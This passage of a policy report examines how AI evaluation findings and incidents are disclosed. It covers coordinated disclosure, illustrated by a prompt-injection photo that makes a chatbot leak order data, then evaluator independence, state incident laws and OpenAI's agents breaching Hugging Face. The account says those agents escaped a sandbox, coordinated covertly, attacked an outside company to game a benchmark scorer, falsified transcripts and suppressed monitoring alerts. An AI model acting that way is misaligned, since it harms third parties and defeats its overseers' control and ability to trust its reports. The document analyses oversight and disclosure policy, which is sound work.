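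No single rule determines who receives each part of a finding. The table shows roughly what happens when an outside team finds a serious weakness in a product already on the market. Contracts and laws can change any of it.

| Part of the finding | The developer | Other affected developers | Government | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | At once | Soon, if the attack may work on their systems | If its own institute took part, or a law requires a report | Often, after a fix or a deadline |
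| Severity | At once, though it may dispute the rating | With the warning | In full, if it gets a report | In general terms |
| Effort needed | At once | Sometimes | Usually, if its own institute did the testing | Sometimes, as hours or a success rate |
| Method | In full | Enough to test their own systems | Often in full, if its own institute did the testing | The general type, or nothing |
| Working attack | In full | Privately, if they need it for testing | Mainly when its own testers wrote it | Rarely while it is still dangerous |
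| Fix | Writes it | Sometimes a description they can copy | Sometimes retests it | An announcement, seldom with evidence that it works |

The public often has the weakest information about whether a fix was effective. Transformer objected, for example, that readers had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked.

A report can help attackers even if it withholds the working attack. Suppose an attacker knows 20 types of attack, only one of which works, and needs a week to try each. On average, she finds it in about ten and a half weeks. If a report names the type, she needs only one. Until a flaw is fixed, a careful report might therefore give its severity and the effort required but leave the type vague.

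### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Computer security has a standard way to release the parts of a finding in order, called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. For example, if a researcher discovers that hidden instructions in an uploaded photo can make the furniture retailer's chatbot reveal a stranger's order history, the researcher would report this to those who can fix the chatbot before making it public.

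1. She repeats the attack on test accounts, so that no real customer's data leaks. She records the date, the version of the chatbot and how many attempts succeeded.
2. She sends the retailer a private report, using the contact address it provides for security problems. The report includes the photo.
3. The retailer confirms that it has the report, tries the attack and judges how serious the flaw is. The two sides agree on a date for publication.
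4. They work out who else needs to know. The retailer rents its model from a developer that also supplies an airline, so the airline's chatbot may have the same flaw.
5. The retailer repairs the chatbot, and the researcher attacks it again.
6. She publishes when the repair is in place, or on the agreed date if it isn't. She describes the danger and how often the attack worked, and leaves out the photo if it might still work elsewhere.

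Without a deadline, the retailer could keep putting her off while customers went on using a leaky chatbot. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds in software made by others sets no strict timetable. OpenAI may publish if the vendor agrees or if there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw. It may also inform official bodies, such as the American cybersecurity agency CISA, without the vendor's consent. This flexibility helps volunteer projects that cannot meet a deadline, but it puts less pressure on vendors that ignore reports.

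Ordinary security flaws can be recorded in the CVE list, a public register that gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to flaws that outsiders report in its systems and publishes the records. Its policy covers flaws discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes, so it does not commit OpenAI to listing what its own security staff find in their normal work.

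AI models complicate several of these steps. If the photo works in 20% of attempts, a retailer that tries it five times has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of seeing it fail every time, and may conclude that the researcher was mistaken. Her report therefore needs to include the attack's success rate as well as the attack itself. The retest is also less conclusive, because a repair that stops this photo may not stop a slightly different one. It may also be unclear whose flaw it is, because the retailer wrote the chatbot's instructions, the developer trained the model, and a third company may have supplied the upload tool.

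### Flaws that affect several developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of coordinated disclosure for general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, giving details such as the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might affect. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith testers from legal action. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to the organisations that might need it.

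The centre would be the biggest change. A researcher whose prompt injection works on five companies' agents now has to find five contacts and negotiate five deadlines, and she may well give up after two. With a centre, she would send one report. This would often help, because the attacks that Gray Swan's organisers replayed after a competition often worked on other developers' models.

But a collection of working attacks with no fix yet would be very attractive to a thief. The centre would also need a way to decide who is entitled to a report. A small company hosting an open-weight model may urgently need a warning, but anyone could download the same model and claim to be such a company. The centre could send a general description to a long list of recipients and the attack itself only to organisations that can show they run an affected system.

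Outside researchers can report only what they can test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information about their own systems to government, other developers and independent experts, with the level of detail depending on the recipient. Officials could read about a dangerous ability in full, while competitors received a version without trade secrets. Reporting could begin voluntarily and later become compulsory.

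Such a scheme could cover models that a company uses only internally, which bounty hunters will not see. Officials who received similar reports from three developers could warn a fourth, or tell hospitals to prepare for a new type of attack without explaining how anyone obtained it. The officials would need staff who understand the reports. Unless a law defined "safety-critical", each developer could largely decide for itself what to report.

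### Transluce's rules for two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that evaluates AI models, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that sets out when it discloses findings and to whom. The policy, last updated on 27 August 2026, has separate rules for security vulnerabilities and for what Transluce calls behavioural flaws.

A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly defined and widely regarded as undesirable. Malicious people must also be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Ordinary software flaws generally qualify, and so do a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks.

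Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before anyone else. If the system is already public, it usually publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem. It may also send details to other developers if the attack could work on their systems.

Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to people with mental health problems. For these flaws, it decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. For example, if a chatbot encourages a teenager's eating disorder, her parents can stop her using it as soon as they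 find out, so keeping the flaw secret for sixty days would protect the company more than it would protect her.

Universal jailbreaks don't fit this scheme well. Transluce treats them as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific technical fix, and a jailbreak often has no lasting one. A developer could request repeated extensions by arguing that it was doing its best with an unsolved problem. Transluce can refuse, because the policy requires its agreement for any extension.

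Transluce allows several exceptions. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially if nobody can patch the system, as with open-weight models. It may hold back some attacks to check later whether a fix stops more than the examples it supplied. It may also give no advance notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against them. The last exception gives developers a practical reason to promise the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024.

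Transluce designed the policy to comply with AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Publishing a policy is a modest requirement, but it lets developers know the rules before the test begins and lets readers check whether the evaluator followed them.

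The exception that could matter most is that Transluce may sign confidentiality agreements that prevent it from following the policy. It promises only to act in the policy's spirit as far as those agreements allow. Developers usually demand such an agreement in return for deep access, so the 60-day limit is least dependable for findings that outsiders could not have made on their own.

### Who controls the text

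In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also included time to fix problems before the findings are published.

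In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

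Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

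Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story, because a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. New firms are also the least able to turn down a contract, since they have no reputation yet and need the work.

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but with AI the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, both rivals and people worried about losing control of a company's AI agents would want to know how much of its research those agents do without supervision.

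How a company redacts a finding also affects what readers conclude. Suppose an auditor writes that the retailer's chatbot "disclosed an address in 4 of 50 conversations because the order database never checks who is asking". If the retailer blacks out only the explanation, readers still know how often the chatbot failed. If it blacks out the whole sentence, they know that something is missing. If it deletes the sentence and leaves no gap, they may think the auditor found nothing. An auditor who is free to mention redactions can prevent that misunderstanding without revealing what was removed.

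A company can influence a report without editing it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face breach and said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting their report. A contract guaranteeing editorial independence would not remove that pressure while the developer can decide whom to invite next time.

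In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Later that month, AI executives signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not set out how it should work.

### Stating whether redactions mattered

METR tries to tell readers how much a developer's review has affected its reports. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. In a footnote, METR explained that the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions about risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

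It also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The footnote is unusually useful because it distinguishes what OpenAI did from what it could have done.

For the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood said that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. This is a weaker assurance than METR gave for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the tone had not changed. A change of emphasis can matter to people who read only the summary.

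For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR could therefore base its judgement on more evidence than it could publish.

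Readers cannot check an evaluator's statement that a redaction was unimportant, so they have to trust the evaluator. That is still better than trusting the developer alone, and a false statement would be risky when people at both organizations have seen the unredacted text.

### A 61-page report and a public summary

METR and Redwood had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The news outlet CNA reported that each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the way OpenAI monitors and restricts its own AI agents.

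OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to give the public only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose redactions independently. They said they expected more transparency in future.

There were good reasons to keep most of the 61 pages private. A detailed account of how a company watches its agents would help anyone trying to avoid being watched, conceivably including a later model trained on the report. But disclosing whether OpenAI removed any passages, or how many, would not help an attacker, so the ban on disclosing redactions made the summary harder for readers to judge without making anyone safer.

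The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. By then OpenAI had told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. The evaluators assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot, so even the full report described a system that had already changed.

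### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differed.

| Assessor | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
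| METR | Misaligned behaviour (acting against the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | May publish findings under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Controls its report, apart from redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings as work continues |

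Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, go further than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research calls this freedom to explain its conditions and limitations "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

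A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions in conversation that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of a technical report, but it also means that testimony nobody can document will appear, at most, as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

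Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the pilot's terms in detail. The pilot was to last six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff taking part. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected the conclusions. It can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected those conclusions.

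The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so this rule could hide the kind of problem that prompted the assessments. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, which is much better than leaving them with the team that built the model. But outsiders won't know what the committee read or whether it acted.

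Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. Someone with no tie to either side could read the disputed passage privately and decide whether it contains a trade secret, but Transluce's published terms don't provide for this.

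### The promise of "employee-like access"

Much of the criticism concerns access, which limits what anyone can publish. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with bad news is unlikely to volunteer it this way.

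thezvi makes a related point about OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he argues, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job of an auditor in the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Still, he welcomes the programme as a start, with credible partners.

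Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors investigate or set different terms for each of them. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The different terms do make the reports hard to compare. If Apollo's report spends a full page on a problem that Transluce's doesn't mention, the reason may be a difference in their contracts.

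OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more access than outside red teams had a year earlier, and no law required OpenAI to offer it.

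By early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, one of the assessors, had publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering one part of one model's training. Apollo had already said that the pilot did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In September, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development.

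Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. The evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

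Without such an example, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was blocking the work or the two sides were still settling its scope. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's agreement would at least allow it to explain why, whereas METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions in their October summary.

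## What must be reported as an incident, and does a breach during a test count?

Contracts determine most of what an outside assessor may publish about a test, but the law determines what a developer itself must disclose. American state laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish summaries of their tests and report incidents to a state office, and members of the public cannot request the incident reports. This is nearly the opposite of keeping findings private and making incidents public, as some have argued for.

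### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits of compliance, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains. The table also covers the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice.

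| Law | What large developers must publish about tests | What they must report as an incident | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, by the time a new model is deployed | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
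| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | A report on each new model, including results of risk assessments | The same four kinds | DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Similar to California | The same four kinds | State authorities |
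| EU AI Act and code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | A summary of the developer's safety report, where the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risk | Deaths and serious harm to health, property, the environment, basic rights or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm (5 days for a cybersecurity breach) |

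California's SB 53 requires developers to publish only summaries of test results, and only for catastrophic risks. If a red team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous diet advice to teenagers, the law does not require the company to publish that finding. Giving outside evaluators access to a model does not count as deploying it, so a developer can have an unreleased model tested for months before any report is due. For models it uses internally, a company sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

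A developer may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes. But it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

An incident report in California needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. According to CalMatters (2025), even lawmakers may receive versions without material that companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

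California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying that incident reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. That is a good reason to withhold technical details and sometimes to delay an announcement, but a much weaker reason to keep the public from knowing that an incident happened once the response is over.

The deadlines also run from different points. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, so it can't wait for a complete investigation before reporting. California counts from discovery, which leaves more room to argue about when the company discovered the incident, for example if it had at first seen only a few odd log entries.

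Fines are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. It means any of the following:

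- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get past the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

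A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

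Under the theft category, a developer has no duty to tell California that a model's weights were stolen until someone is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. For reporting, the legislature could have used the broader version of this category in SB 53's whistleblower protections, which includes damage to property.

Deception is the only category of incident under SB 53 that doesn't require harm, and it covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose testers give a model a staged opportunity to switch off its monitor, and it does so while telling them that the monitor is still running. SB 53 does not make the company report this finding as an incident. Without this exception, the law could discourage such tests. The exception would not apply if the model did the same thing while writing routine code for the company's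 engineers.

Many cases will fall between these two. For example, testers might measure how well a model can break into a practice network and find that it deceived them while doing so. They designed the test to elicit hacking, so whether the exception applies depends on how broadly one reads "this behavior". A lawyer for the company would say the phrase covers rule-breaking in a hacking test, while a lawyer for the state would say it covers only the particular deception the test was designed to elicit.

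The other three categories contain no exception for tests. If an experiment caused the loss of control of a frontier model and somebody died, the developer would have to report it, whatever the experiment was for. A breach during a test can therefore count as an incident under these laws, but one that hurts nobody will usually count only if it involved deception.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access.

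METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also got out of containment, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They gained access to a limited amount of private data, but nobody was physically hurt.

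Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, OpenAI's monitoring missed an attack by hundreds of its agents, and a law that relied on OpenAI to notice the incident would have depended on Hugging Face to alert it.

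OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days on site from 29 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and published their report on 26 August.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the benchmark's answers, as commentators had understood in July. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the benchmark, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and still joined in. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

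Other developers that run hacking tests can learn from this to check their benchmarks for impossible tasks and to stop assuming that separate agents will stay separate. They could not have learned either lesson just from knowing that the breach happened.

OpenAI limited METR's team to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's handling of the investigation, its planned repairs, and a later attack in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not run new experiments on the unreleased model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The report is good evidence of what the agents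 did during those days, but not of whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming.

### Why OpenAI may not have had to report it

The attack was plainly an incident in the ordinary sense of the word, since it went beyond the agreed bounds of a test and breached someone else's systems. Arnold and Llerena examined the legal position soon after OpenAI's announcement and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the state definition. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time.

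With no injuries and no damage on the scale of $1 billion, only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions, all of which an event has to meet:

- **Deception of the developer.** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether they had tried to hide it.
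- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably true. The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, and as far as anyone knew it was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet. The attack did limited damage, which is a long way from mass injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible misbehaviour more dangerous.

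METR's August report strengthens the argument about deception, because falsifying a transcript is hard to describe as merely solving the task. But the agents that studied how to falsify transcripts expected an automatic scorer to read them, so a court would have to decide whether fooling a scoring program counts as deceiving the company that runs it.

If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, a report to California would have been due by 5 August, three weeks before the evidence of falsified transcripts became public. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only through the investigation a report is supposed to start.

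A narrow definition has some merit. Reports of agents that sent a stray request to a website could overwhelm a small state office, and developers need to know in advance what they have to report. OpenAI also published an account of the attack without a legal order. However, Hugging Face had already disclosed it, so OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence of what a company would do if the victim hadn't noticed.

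The European code seems to fit this kind of event better, because its timetable covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that has never been on the market. The European Commission also could not enforce the duty until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

### One test supplier, four announcements

Irregular is a security firm that tests models for several AI developers. During its tests in May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told these developers in late July and that they made separate announcements over seven weeks. Google was the last to do so, confirming in mid-September, about four months after the event, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

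Irregular has since confirmed that all four disclosures concerned the same issue. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Constantin argues that because the disclosures concern one badly configured test environment, they are mainly evidence about how companies manage a supplier, and that they would be alarming evidence about what the models can do if four developers had lost control of four models.

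The distinction is fair when judging the models. An agent that attacks a computer because its instructions call the machine a practice target has not obviously misbehaved, and OpenAI's agents in July had much less of an excuse. The difference matters less to the companies whose systems the models entered, because they had not agreed to take part in a test and had to make the same repairs either way.

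These breaches seem unlikely to qualify as critical safety incidents in California, because there is no sign of physical injury and the models were apparently doing what the testers had asked. So the developers could choose when to disclose them. The delay probably hurt other testing firms and their clients most, since they might have had the same fault in their own systems. Readers of the early announcements could not have known that the breaches had a common cause, which was the most useful information.

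Irregular knew about all four cases before the public did, but SB 53 requires only developers to report. A testing firm may file a report in California, as any member of the public may, but it has commercial reasons not to report its clients. A law requiring evaluators to report breaches of outside systems would have produced one warning instead of four.

### Is it cheap to disclose an incident?

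The case for private findings assumes in part that disclosing an incident has few drawbacks and warns others. The claim that it warns others holds up fairly well. California says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the breach of Hugging Face. That doesn't prove that the publicity led them to look, but people look harder for a problem they know exists. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, METR was calling for companies to log such events systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

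The claim about cost is weaker, because disclosure often harms the victim first. Hugging Face had to tell its users about a breach it had not caused, and for five days those users did not know who was responsible. Other victims may have better reasons to want a breach kept quiet, at least for a while. California says OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Naming a health agency before it has secured its systems would point criminals to a vulnerable target.

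A developer can usually avoid this problem by announcing that its agents breached an outside organisation and withholding the organisation's name until it is ready. Giving victims a veto over the whole announcement would go too far, because a developer could then offer a victim money or free services to stay silent.

Early disclosure can also be wrong. OpenAI was still investigating while METR's team was on the premises, and both groups' understanding kept changing. An announcement in the first week would probably have been mistaken about why the agents did it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, then a full report after the company has dealt with the incident. SB 53 similarly lets a developer amend its report when it learns more.

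The premise fails most clearly when an incident exposes a flaw that can still be exploited. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. Anyone who learned the details before the software's maker fixed the vulnerability could have used it against others. In that respect the incident contained a finding, and the case for withholding the details was as strong as if a red team had discovered them.

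But a developer can announce that an attack happened, and what it did, without explaining how. Some flaws revealed by an incident also have no quick fix. If agents tend to work together to cheat on impossible tasks, further training may reduce the tendency over months or years. If the developer were allowed to stay silent until it had fixed every flaw, it could delay the announcement indefinitely. The delay should apply only to the software vulnerability, which the developer can finish repairing.

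Investigations are also expensive. METR's team used $400,000 of computing to examine about one week of activity, not counting staff time. Few companies outside the largest could afford that for every incident, which is a practical reason to reserve full investigations for the worst ones.

### The lawsuit

The largest cost to OpenAI may come from the courts. After the breach, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", although it was in internal testing and the public never had access to it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, issued a subpoena, and sued on 16 November.

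The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and endangered people by using an environment it had not secured to test models it knew were dangerous. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

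The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it had not volunteered to the public. The figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the cases and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

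OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would keep working with the attorney general. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* describes Bonta defending the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. There was no sign of a ruling by then, and the claims remain allegations.

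Bonta's suit is mainly about unsafe testing, so most of the harm it does to OpenAI comes from the attack rather than from OpenAI's decision to disclose it. OpenAI's publications did give the state more to quote. The complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could conclude that it is safer to publish less, but much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI withheld, and a company that had said nothing after Hugging Face's announcement would hardly have escaped attention.

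### OpenAI's own deadlines

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. Asianet Newsable, relaying a report by Axios, describes how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
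| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed limit; cases involving third parties can take longer |

Six business days is about 8 calendar days and 12 business days is about 16, so even the second track's deadline is nearly as short as California's for reporting a disaster. OpenAI also makes its reports public.

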